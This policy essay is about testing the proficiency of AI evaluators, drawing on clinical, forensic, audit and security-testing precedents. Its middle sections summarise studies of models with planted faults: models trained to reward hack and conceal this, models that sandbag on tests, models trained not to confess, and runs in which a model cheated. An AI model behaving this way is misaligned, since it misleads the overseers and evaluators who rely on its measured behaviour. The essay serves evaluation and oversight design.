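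More than 200 laboratories provided samples for a test of either cholesterol or theophylline, an asthma drug that is dangerous in excess. Rej reports that, for theophylline, every laboratory with a poor proficiency score also produced unreliable patient results. Of the laboratories with good scores, 94% produced reliable patient results and 6% did not.

For cholesterol, 88% of patients' results were within 10% of the reference value, compared with about 85% of results in the proficiency tests. On this evidence, the laboratories did at least as well in routine work as in the tests.

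These results are encouraging, but they come from two substances that are stable and easy to measure against a reference. Rej himself warned that samples from patients and samples from test providers go through different steps. A proficiency test usually covers only the analysis, so it won't reveal that a nurse labelled the wrong tube or that a doctor never received the report. In AI evaluation, a comparable step outside the analysis is asking the developer for the right version of the model, which Larkfield's biologists forgot to do. If the authority gave them the right version for a proficiency test, they might pass and still make the mistake in a real evaluation.

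### Special treatment

Before CLIA, some laboratories gave all their proficiency test samples to their most experienced analyst. Others measured each sample several times and reported the average, or called another laboratory to compare answers before submitting them.

Averaging repeated measurements can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a laboratory's results vary twice as much as they should. If it measures a test sample once, it has a 13% chance of an unacceptable z-score. If it measures the sample four times and reports the average, the chance falls to 0.3%, the same as for a laboratory that meets the standard. But it measures patients' samples only once, so their results still vary twice as much as they should.

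The current rules, which FindLaw reproduces, require the laboratory to mix test samples with its regular work. The usual staff must run them with the usual methods and measure each one as many times as they would a patient's sample. The analyst and the laboratory's director must sign a statement that the laboratory did this. Laboratories can't discuss their results with one another until after the deadline.

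A laboratory also can't send a test sample to another laboratory for an analysis it is certified to do itself. This is called referral, and a laboratory that does it intentionally can lose its certificate for at least a year. The ban applies even if the laboratory would normally send a patient's sample elsewhere for confirmation, in which case it has to stop before that step.

Some laboratories have broken the rule anyway. CMS describes cases in which a laboratory submitted its results online, obtained another laboratory's results for the same sample, and then changed its own. To make this easier to detect, CMS proposed that providers either accept only one submission or keep a record of every change. Thompson and colleagues suggest that a provider can also make copying harder by secretly sending different samples to different laboratories in the same round.

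Nobody can easily check whether a laboratory gave the work to its best analyst or took extra, unrecorded measurements. Thompson and colleagues concede that providers mostly can't detect or prevent this extra effort. They blame it on laboratories using their scores to impress customers and accreditors. Making an AI evaluator's licence depend on its score would strengthen this incentive.

Special treatment doesn't always help. In Rej's experience, it can also make scores worse, because staff are departing from their normal routine.

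### Announced and blind tests

New York State compared laboratories' results on tests they expected with their results on tests they didn't. For measurements of gases and acidity in blood, it mailed four sets of samples on a schedule, and an inspector brought a fifth set on an unannounced visit. Laboratories averaged 91.6% on the mailed samples and 87.6% on the surprise ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Scores on the mailed samples explained about half of the variation in scores on the surprise ones.

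The staff still knew the inspector's samples were a test. They had no time to recalibrate a machine or replace an electrode, but they could concentrate harder than usual. The comparison therefore measures the effect of advance preparation and probably understates the effect of special treatment.

In a blind test, the staff think the sample comes from an ordinary customer. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, sent prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories through drug treatment clinics, as if they came from patients. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 19% to 100% on samples containing amphetamines and from 0% to 100% on samples containing cocaine. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took more care over samples they knew were tests. Drug testing has changed a great deal since 1985, so these error rates are no guide to laboratories now, but they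 show how bad routine work can become without blind checks.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has run blind tests in several departments since 2015. Its quality staff make up cases with known answers, such as blood containing a known amount of alcohol, and submit them along with evidence from real crimes. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the centre submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

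*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers the centre's fingerprint cases. Examiners received 376 prints in 144 blind cases and never matched a print to the wrong person, although they did make other kinds of errors.

Houston's programme shows that a busy laboratory can run blind tests for years without most of its analysts noticing. It doesn't show how much better the analysts would have done on announced tests, because the centre didn't design it as an experiment. The centre also tests itself, so the programme works only if managers want to know about mistakes. To run blind tests, an outside authority would have to find real customers willing to submit its samples as their own, and they might not want to deceive a laboratory they depend on.

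### Random re-checks in Gujarat

An authority can repeat some of the real work, as New York did with its leftover samples, instead of inventing customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied a system that included such re-checks in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

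The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution, probably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

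The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from the re-checks, because it also changed how auditors were assigned and paid. If an AI authority copied only the re-checks and let developers keep choosing and paying their evaluators, it might get a much smaller effect.

The auditors' main problem was also honesty rather than skill. Some worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately for the plants under the new one, so they clearly knew how to take a measurement, and better training would have made little difference. But a re-check can expose an incompetent auditor as well as a dishonest one, since either way the second measurement will differ from the first. The FRONTIER Act would already let the Under Secretary order a repeat of an earlier AI assessment. If the Under Secretary randomly chose some of the assessments to repeat, evaluators would have to do every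 assessment knowing it might be checked.

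## Can AI evaluators be given proficiency tests?

No one appears to run a regular proficiency test for evaluators of frontier AI. But government institutes and researchers have tried two designs, either of which could become such a test. In the first, several evaluators test the same model and compare their results. In the second, an examiner trains a model to have a hidden fault, and the evaluators try to find it.

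### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. All three belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which mainly wanted to learn how to test jointly. The network used public question sets, even though it thought some were too easy to tell good models apart.

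On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the US institute measured the model's accuracy at 96.4%, the UK institute at 94.8% and the Singapore institute at 89.9%. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples. When the teams compared their code and records, they found that the gap came from limits on the length of the model's reasoning and from the way their software picked out the model's final answer. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

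On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the UK institute recorded a score of 73.3, Singapore's recorded 77.5 and the US institute recorded 82.7. No one had made a mistake this time. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two had given it only basic ones.

Singapore's result stood out on the maths problems because of a technical fault, and the US result did on the reading test because the US team had elicited more from the model. The scores alone couldn't have distinguished the fault from the better elicitation, and the margins of error didn't help. The UK and US teams gave margins of less than half a point on the reading test, but their scores were more than nine points apart.

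The institutes were working together, so this wasn't a proficiency test, in which Singapore couldn't have corrected its 89.9% after submitting it.

### Larger joint exercises

The Network's second exercise, in the first half of 2025, compared evaluators much less directly. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models' safeguards in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Australia repeated the Mandarin Chinese tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, while other members mostly helped translate prompts and grade the answers.

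The third exercise tested AI agents and involved Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. In the hacking part, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two sets of challenges, one of 40 and one of 79. They started with the same settings, then each varied different ones. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of challenge set affected the success rate more than any setting did.

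The exercise also showed how faulty test items could make a good evaluator look bad. A keyword search found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A provider of proficiency tests would have to check its tasks carefully for such faults.

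Chance also affects an evaluator's score. In the larger challenge set, one model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. Two equally skilled evaluators could therefore get different scores if they ran each task only once. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, but five more made little difference.

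Grading was another source of disagreement. In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the organisers used two AI models as judges. One disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other about whether an agent had done anything harmful. If a provider let each evaluator grade its own results, the proficiency test might end up measuring differences in opinion.

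### The Network's advice to evaluators

The group, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first best-practice document for outside evaluators in July 2026. The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises evaluators to split their test questions into three separate sets: a handful to explore how the model behaves, typically 70% to 80% to improve their instructions and settings, and the rest only for the final score. It warns that evaluators often mistakenly tune on the questions whose results they later report.

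Evaluators should also record every change they make, read transcripts to look for cheating, and have people check a sample of any grading done by AI. An examiner could assess evaluators against much of this advice, for instance by checking an evaluator's records to see whether it kept the three sets apart.

But the document doesn't propose any test of evaluators, and it covers only ready-made tests that software can grade, which are a small part of a designated evaluator's work. It leaves out safeguard testing, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and how evaluators should build their own tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

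The document advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps, because a faulty copy of a model may perform worse than the original. This is sensible in ordinary work but would spoil a proficiency test, because an evaluator with a weak harness could see that its score was too low and keep adjusting until it matched. The test provider would need a model or a set of tasks with no published scores.

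### An outlier that may be right

Suppose five evaluators each run the same model once on the same 100 hacking tasks, using their own harnesses. They report success rates of 42%, 44%, 45%, 47% and 61%. The provider takes the median, 45%, as the assigned value, and allows a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The fifth evaluator's z-score is:

z = (61 − 45) / 5 = 3.2

Under the usual limits, the fifth evaluator's result is unacceptable and the other four are well within the acceptable range. But the fifth evaluator may have built the best harness, just as the US institute wrote the best instructions for the reading test. In that case the model can solve at least 61% of the tasks, and the consensus value is too low. If the provider used 61% as the assigned value, the other four would score −3.8, −3.4, −3.2 and −2.8. The first three would fail and the last would get a warning.

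The fifth evaluator may also have counted runs in which the model cheated as successes, as happened in METR's first-pass results for GPT-5.4. Chance probably doesn't explain the result, because random variation over 100 tasks has a standard deviation of at most about 5 points.

The provider can find out by reading the records of the fifth evaluator's successful runs. For a test of how much a model can do, it would make sense to use the highest score that passes this check as the assigned value, and mark the other evaluators on how far they fall short of it. An evaluator would then gain from building a better harness rather than risk failing because of it. The provider would also have to set a common computing budget, or the richest firm might score highest by running the model for longer.

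Even the highest score would be only a lower limit on what the model can do. The provider could avoid this problem by making everyone use the same harness. An unusual score would then probably mean a mistake, and the median would be a reasonable assigned value, but the test would no longer measure how well evaluators elicit the model's capabilities.

### Finding a planted fault

A model with a deliberately planted fault, or planted-flaw model, gives the examiner something close to an answer key.

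Marks and colleagues used this design in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this aim when questioned. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The result shows that people can uncover a hidden aim, but it comes from one fault in one model.

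Another team had a much harder time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two sides. One side prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or underperforming, on some tests. The other three were sound but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

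The team trying to identify the sandbagging models had three or four people and 160 person-hours. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging the three that weren't. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

Training was the most effective technique. After the team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, the model showed its full ability. But the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator without permission to fine-tune a model couldn't have tried this. A provider should therefore give evaluators the access they would have in a real job, or it may fail them for something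 the developer controls.

The study used a scoring rule that would suit a proficiency test. To win, the team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any sound model was. It also had to present clear evidence for each accusation. Without sound models in the test, an evaluator could get full marks by calling every model faulty.

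The design also helps with capability tests, which otherwise have no good reference material. The organisers could restore a sandbagging model's performance at will, so they could measure how much ability it was hiding. A provider could use such a model to test how much of that ability an evaluator recovered. The model might be able to do more than the provider had measured, but the provider would still know if an evaluator had missed some of the measured ability.

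### Some faults are much harder to find

AuditBench has many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An AI agent using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could repeat the test because it can start afresh each time, whereas people can't retake a test once they know the answer.

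The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, and the worst lowered it to 22.3% by leading the agent to investigate problems that weren't there. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. A regulator would have little use for an evaluation report that listed ten possible faults if at least nine of them were wrong.

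The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If a provider used the easy group one year and the hard group the next, evaluators' scores could fall by half even if their skills hadn't changed.

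A provider could reduce this problem by first running a standard agent on every model, then giving each evaluator a set of models with similar average difficulty. The agent's results would be only a rough guide to difficulty, since people may easily spot some faults that an agent misses.

### How many faults does a test need?

Suppose Larkfield tests four models with planted flaws and finds the flaw in three. Its observed success rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so it could be a very good evaluator or a very bad one.

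Larkfield would have to find 14 faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that it finds more than 80% of them. An evaluator that finds exactly 80% has a 4.4% chance of doing this (0.8¹⁴). Its chance of finding 13 in a row is 5.5%, just over the 5% allowed. If the provider allowed one miss, the test would need 22 models.

The table gives an evaluator's chance of passing each of these tests, assuming its results on different models are independent.

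| Share of faults the evaluator finds | Finds at least 3 of 4 | Finds 14 of 14 | Finds at least 21 of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| 90% | 95% | 23% | 34% |
| 80% | 82% | 4% | 5% |
| 60% | 48% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The test with 14 models would reject about half of the evaluators that find 95% of faults, and these may be the best available. The test with four models is much fairer to good evaluators, and it still catches most evaluators that find only 30% of faults. It can't show that an evaluator is good, but an authority could use it to decide which firms to examine more closely.

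An authority could spread the 14 models over several rounds. At four a quarter, this would take more than ten months, so the early results would be out of date by the end.

An evaluator's results on different faults probably wouldn't be independent. A firm that had never learned to study a model's internal activity might miss every fault that can only be found that way. The test provider should therefore include different kinds of fault and report which kinds an evaluator missed, as well as its total score.

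### Does finding planted faults predict finding natural ones?

No one seems to have directly tested whether planted faults are easier to find than those that develop naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect they may be, because planting a fault with a short course of extra training changes only a small and recognisable part of a model. A natural fault could be more spread out.

Taylor and colleagues give reasons why a model that sandbagged on its own could be easier or harder to catch than a model with a planted flaw. Their sandbagging models didn't need to reason about what they were doing, so evaluators had no plan to read. A model that sandbagged on its own might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt when an evaluator tried to bring out its abilities, which would make it harder to catch.

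The AuditBench results are a reason for caution, because success on one kind of planted fault didn't always carry over to another. Tools for examining a model's internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. If a method doesn't work on both kinds of planted fault, its success on one is weak evidence that it will work on natural faults. A skilled team might do better than the agent, though, by noticing that a tool wasn't helping and trying something else.

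A provider could bring its tests closer to real conditions by using natural faults. Developers sometimes discover a problem in an early version of a model and fix it before release. If a developer hadn't published the problem, it could lend the faulty version to the provider, and evaluators could try to find the same problem. This would resemble New York's use of leftover patient samples. However, the test would include only faults that somebody had already found, and the most dangerous may be ones that everybody has missed.

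An authority could also compare evaluators' scores on planted faults with their record in real evaluations. It would need enough cases in which an evaluator missed a serious fault that later came to light, and these may take years to accumulate. Until then, a very poor score is a good reason to doubt an evaluator, but a perfect score is a much weaker reason to trust it.

### How security testers are tested

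Computer security has a similar problem, since products and attacks keep changing and no one has a complete list of a product's flaws. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, licenses private laboratories to look for those flaws and sets them challenges to test their skills. The challenges are annual according to *Inter-CESTI* (2020), an article by the agency and the laboratories, but every two years according to Boutoille (2020), a researcher at one of the laboratories.

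In 2019, all ten laboratories licensed for one French certification scheme evaluated the same device, an encrypted USB drive that ANSSI had designed. Each laboratory received an open sample that it could reprogram, a locked sample like a customer's, and a document describing what the device was supposed to protect.

According to ANSSI's *Inter-CESTI* (2020), the slides from a talk about the exercise, the laboratories had 20 days to submit a test plan. Twenty days after that, ANSSI told each laboratory which security features to evaluate, and they had 25 days to deliver their reports. ANSSI judged their plans and methods as well as their findings.

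ANSSI also deliberately gave laboratories that specialised in software mostly hardware tests, and gave hardware specialists more software tests. It was considering a new licensing category for devices that require both skills, and wanted to know whether the existing laboratories could cope. It concluded that all ten had worked effectively outside their specialism, which supported creating the category.

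This conclusion is encouraging but not very strong evidence. The laboratories had different tasks, so no one can rank them on the results, and the laboratories helped write the article. But the exercise shows how an examiner can judge work without an answer key. No laboratory found a direct way to break into the device, and ANSSI didn't know in advance every weakness they would find, but its experts could still judge the work because they had built the device.

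An AI authority could use the same approach before extending an evaluator's scope. It might ask Larkfield's network team to evaluate a multi-agent system that a government institute had already studied for months. The institute's staff wouldn't know everything the system could do, but they would probably recognise a poor test plan.

The payment card industry runs a more routine test. Its standards council approves companies that scan merchants' systems for weaknesses, and each year these companies must scan the council's test network. This is closer to a planted-flaw test, since the council knows which weaknesses the network contains.

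On 25 August 2026, CREST, a nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity firms, began offering an accreditation for testing the security of AI systems. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods, tools and quality controls, along with the evidence behind its conclusions. The firm must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a client's systems, but it can apply for both together.

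Tarre's list of requirements doesn't include a practical test on an AI system with known flaws. CREST's chief executive said that offering to test AI systems is different from showing that one can do it well. A practical test would be the most direct way for evaluators to show that they can.

### Keeping the test secret and up to date

The 56 AuditBench models and the models from the sandbagging study are public. Evaluators can practise on them, but a firm could also learn the answers before a test. A test provider would need unpublished models for each round, and should run them on its own computers so that no one could copy them.

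Evaluators might also share answers. Giving each firm a different selection of models would make this harder, but the scores would be more difficult to compare, and the provider would have to train more models.

The need for secrecy conflicts with good scientific practice. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Network members agree that others should be able to replicate an evaluation, but they haven't settled how much evaluators should disclose. A proficiency test provider could publish its scoring method immediately and the models a year later, when they would be too old to reuse.

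The age of the test models is likely to be a bigger problem than leaks. AuditBench and the sandbagging study both relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, which is far less capable than current frontier models. An evaluator that can find a fault in that model by asking a few hundred questions may be unable to investigate a team of agents that works for days. The best solution would be for developers to plant faults in their newest models and let evaluators examine those models on the developers' own computers. But a developer might not want to create a more dangerous version of its best model, and it would know the answers to a test taken by the firms that evaluate it.

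Old tests would still have some use. The maths problems in the Network's first exercise were too easy for the model, but they revealed an error in Singapore's software. A provider could use cheap, outdated models to check for basic mistakes several times a year, and save the newest models for a harder annual test.

### Who would pay?

The team in the sandbagging study spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, a test with 14 models would take 672 person-hours, or about four weeks for a team of four. At an assumed $200 an hour, staff would cost about $134,000, excluding computing. This is between a fifth and a half of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at the lightest level. Staff for a test with four models would cost about $38,000.

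The provider would also have to pay to train the models, confirm that the intended faults were present and check that the other models had no such faults. With only a few evaluators to share the expense, fees could be very high, so a government would probably have to cover much of the cost.

An authority could reduce the burden on evaluators by counting the test towards any minimum amount of practice required of them. If the FRONTIER Act passed, a US authority could also compare evaluators using any repeat assessments that the government ordered under it.

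### When the software passes instead of the staff

An evaluator could run an automated agent on every model with a planted flaw and submit whatever the agent found. The authority would then learn that the firm had a good agent, but not whether its staff could tell when the agent was wrong.

Banning AI tools from proficiency tests would make the tests less realistic, because evaluators already use AI to search transcripts and will probably use it more. Clinical laboratories must test proficiency samples with their usual staff and methods, and that rule seems a better model. Under a similar rule, an evaluator could use any tool it also uses in its paid work, but would have to list those tools in its report.

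The provider could also run the best public agents on the models beforehand. An evaluator would get little credit for finding faults that an agent had found easily. Its results on the harder faults would show what its staff added.

Finally, the examiners could question the people who signed the report. They might ask why the team dismissed a particular lead, or give the team a false finding from an automated tool and see whether anyone noticed. In AuditBench, one tool's summaries plainly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery and missed the hidden behaviour. A competent tester reading the same summaries should be able to correct the mistake.

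## When should a designation be narrowed, suspended or revoked?

If Larkfield's network team fails a test with planted flaws, revoking the firm's whole designation would also deprive the authority of whatever the firm still does well. Established systems include several milder responses and mostly reserve the harshest for dishonesty.

### From correction to withdrawal

An authority can tell a body to correct a fault, or it can monitor the body more closely, narrow its scope, suspend it or withdraw its status. The table compares three systems: ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors; CLIA, the US law on clinical laboratories; and Article 46 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which covers notified bodies for medical devices.

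| Response | ISO/IEC 17011 | CLIA | Article 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Body finds the cause and fixes the fault by a deadline | Plan of correction, with at most 12 months to finish | Corrective measures |
| Closer checks | Extraordinary assessment | On-site monitor, at the laboratory's expense | Extra visits, under other articles |
| Loss of part of the scope | Reduced scope | Certificate limited to certain specialties | Restriction or partial withdrawal |
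| Suspension | Allowed | Temporary stop to testing | Up to one year, renewable once |
| Loss of status | Withdrawal | Revocation, after a hearing | Full withdrawal |

The CLIA rules are the most detailed. A laboratory with a minor deficiency must submit an acceptable plan to correct it. If a laboratory breaks one of the main conditions for certification, CMS, the agency in charge, can dictate the corrections, fine the laboratory for each day of non-compliance or send in a monitor. According to the eCFR, the monitor checks progress but can't hire staff or run the laboratory. CMS can also limit, suspend or revoke the certificate without trying these measures first.

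Under *42 C.F.R. Subpart R*, CMS can't revoke a laboratory's certificate until a judge has held a hearing and upheld the decision. But it can suspend or limit the certificate before the hearing, with as little as five days' notice, if the laboratory's failures put patients in immediate jeopardy and it hasn't fixed them. It can also do so if the laboratory refuses an inspection or a reasonable request for information. An AI authority would need a similar power to suspend or limit an evaluator's designation quickly while it decided whether to revoke it. It couldn't allow 12 months for corrections, because models' time horizons grow about tenfold in that time.

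Automatic penalties are mostly for cheating. CMS must revoke the certificate of a laboratory that intentionally sends a proficiency test sample to another laboratory and reports that laboratory's results as its own. ISO/IEC 17011, as quoted in *Immediate Suspension of the Department of Forensic Sciences' ANAB Accreditation* (Sale, 2021), requires an accreditor to begin withdrawing accreditation when it has evidence of fraud or deliberate concealment. For ordinary incompetence, CMS weighs how serious the failure is, how long it has lasted and whether the laboratory has made progress.

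### Certificates the body has already issued

When an EU authority withdraws a notified body's designation, devices with that body's certificates may already be in use in hospitals. Under Article 46, as adopted in 2017, the authority must assess how its decision affects existing certificates. It must also require the body to suspend or withdraw any it wrongly issued, if this is necessary to keep devices on the market safe.

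The other certificates can stay valid for nine months after a withdrawal if the authority in the manufacturer's country confirms that the devices have no safety issue and another notified body accepts immediate responsibility for them in writing. The new body must finish assessing the devices within 12 months of the withdrawal. The same authority can extend the certificates by three months at a time, for up to 12 months in total.

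A suspension is less disruptive. The certificates can remain valid if, within a month, the authority finds no safety issue and sets out a timetable for fixing the body's problems. They can also remain valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension and says whether the body can still look after its existing ones. If it can't, each manufacturer has three months to show that another body has temporarily taken over.

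Some of an AI evaluator's old reports can remain sound even though the time horizon of frontier models grows nearly sixfold in nine months. Suppose Larkfield's method worked for models with a time horizon of up to eight hours. Its report on a model with a two-hour horizon may still be sound, even if last month's report on a model with a 20-hour horizon isn't. The authority could sort the reports by how capable the models were and repeat the doubtful evaluations. It would also need to check whether a new agent framework had made any of the older models more dangerous.

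### The Washington forensic laboratory

In January 2016, an examiner at Washington DC's Department of Forensic Sciences compared two spent cartridge cases and concluded that the same gun had fired both. Three colleagues later agreed. All four were wrong, according to SNA International's *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021), which the city commissioned from a team of 13 specialists.

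The prosecutors who used the laboratory's evidence uncovered the mistake when outside examiners they hired in early 2020 concluded that the cartridge cases came from different guns. When the laboratory re-examined the cases, one of its examiners attributed them to the same gun and two attributed them to different guns. Its managers reported the result as inconclusive. SNA International thought the evidence didn't support that result and saw it as an attempt to reconcile the examiners' conclusions.

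ANAB, the laboratory's accreditor, had several chances to find the problem. It assessed the firearms unit on site in July 2020, carried out surveillance in August, and issued a new scope in October that still included firearms. The DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB WebEx Board Meeting Minutes* (2021) describe an assessment, probably the July one, that ANAB carried out at the laboratory's request, partly to check the staff's competence.

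In March 2021, outside experts working for the prosecutors recommended that the firearms unit stop work immediately. ANAB suspended the entire laboratory's accreditation on 2 April (Forensic Magazine, *ANAB Suspends DC Crime Lab’s Accreditation*, 2021) and withdrew it on 2 May. The certificate would otherwise have run until the end of 2022.

Sale, an ANAB vice president, wrote that there was credible evidence that the laboratory had deliberately concealed information from the assessors. This helps explain why they missed the problem in the firearms unit, but SNA International found other weaknesses that are harder to blame on concealment. A contractor re-examined 45 fingerprint cases and found that in 42 of them the laboratory had wrongly judged which prints were good enough to use. All the fingerprint staff had passed their proficiency tests between March 2019 and October 2021. The tests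 probably covered matching prints but not the earlier decision about which prints to compare.

ANAB's surveillance had missed a problem at this laboratory before. In 2014 an expert working for the prosecutors questioned how its staff interpreted DNA from more than one person. ANAB made a surveillance visit that September and issued a new certificate in February 2015. Two months later, while following up the prosecutors' complaint, it found eight major failures and suspended DNA testing until February 2016. The laboratory's investigation of the causes didn't extend to its other units, which SNA International called a missed opportunity.

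The 2021 withdrawal of accreditation also stopped the chemistry unit's drug testing. SNA International reviewed 26 of that unit's case files and found proper methods and correct interpretations. It thought the chemistry and DNA units could each finish their corrections within weeks, but they didn't regain accreditation until December 2023, 31 months after losing it (WTOP, *DC crime lab appears to regain partial accreditation*, 2023). The fingerprint unit didn't regain it until January 2025 (DC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Bowser Announces Reaccreditation of DC Department of Forensic Sciences*, 2025).

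The city could manage such a long closure because federal and private laboratories took over the work, which *DC Crime Lab Regains Partial Accreditation* describes. SNA International also recommended re-examining the casework behind every report that the firearms and fingerprint units had issued since the laboratory opened in 2012.

### Test results the FDA refused to accept

The FDA used a different penalty against two Chinese companies that test medical devices, Mid-Link and SDWH. It stopped accepting their data.

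In September 2024 the FDA sent both companies warning letters about poor laboratory oversight and animal care violations. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reported the following April that the agency had rejected all of Mid-Link's study data. Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025) reported on 22 May that the agency had rejected all study data from both companies.

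FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* reports that Mid-Link had in several instances copied results from another study or created false or otherwise invalid data. The agency made the same finding about SDWH. It will reject every study from each testing facility until the company adequately addresses the problems.

The FDA discovered the copying itself, by analysing the data it had received. A manufacturer would have struggled to do this because, as FDA Law Blog's *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns* points out, a client can't tell whether a laboratory has given the same data to somebody else. The FDA's ordinary oversight had already raised concerns about the quality of the companies' data, in the earlier warning letters. It is unclear whether an accreditor was also checking either company.

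An AI authority that received every evaluator's report could make similar comparisons. For example, it could check whether reports on different models contain identical transcripts, which they shouldn't. A developer that sees only its own report couldn't spot the duplication.

Refusing data works quickly, but it also hurts clients. Alston & Bird note that the decision affected every applicant that had hired Mid-Link, including some that may have done nothing wrong. The decision also didn't end the wider problem. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) describes another FDA notice, issued on 25 June 2026, about three firms.

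### When the EU made every body reapply

When an authority raises its standards before enough bodies are ready to meet them, the number of designated bodies can fall sharply. This happened in the EU after a 2017 regulation required every notified body for medical devices to apply for a new designation if it wanted to continue. There were around 80 bodies in 2012, but only about 20 had a new designation when the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By 2025 there were about 50.

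Certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. According to the Commission's figures, manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications under the new rules by October 2022 and received about 2,000 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates still needed replacing. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

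Manufacturers blamed the delay on a shortage of notified bodies and on slow, unpredictable reviews. Notified bodies replied that manufacturers had applied late and sent incomplete files. The regulation also required more evidence for many devices, the pandemic disrupted factory visits, and Brexit removed the British notified bodies from the EU system.

The Commission's figures partly support both sides. Notified bodies had issued only one certificate for every four applications, which suggests a bottleneck. But manufacturers had applied to replace fewer than half of their old certificates, so many manufacturers were probably late too. Capacity also fell by less than the drop from 80 bodies to 20 suggests, because notified bodies vary greatly in size.

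The EU couldn't let the old certificates expire on schedule without risking shortages of medical devices. An authority has the same problem when it threatens to revoke the designation of a body that nobody can replace, so the body knows that the authority probably won't do it.

This could easily happen with AI evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot that lets the state approve at most five independent verification organizations. If only two of the five could test for biological risks and one was busy, the state would find it very hard to remove the other.

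To see this weakness in advance, the authority would need to know which evaluators could start work in each specialty next month and whether developers had already agreed to give them access.

### Proving that a method is obsolete

The FRONTIER Act would make revocation mandatory once the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security found an IVO's methods obsolete. The U.S. House text doesn't define "obsolete" or say what evidence would be enough for that finding.

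An outdated harness is much more dangerous than tasks that have become too easy, because it makes a capable model look weak. The easiest evidence to collect would be that the best models pass nearly all of an evaluator's tasks, but this kind of obsolescence is often fairly harmless. If a model passes every hacking task, the evaluator will still report that the model is very capable, even though it can't say how capable.

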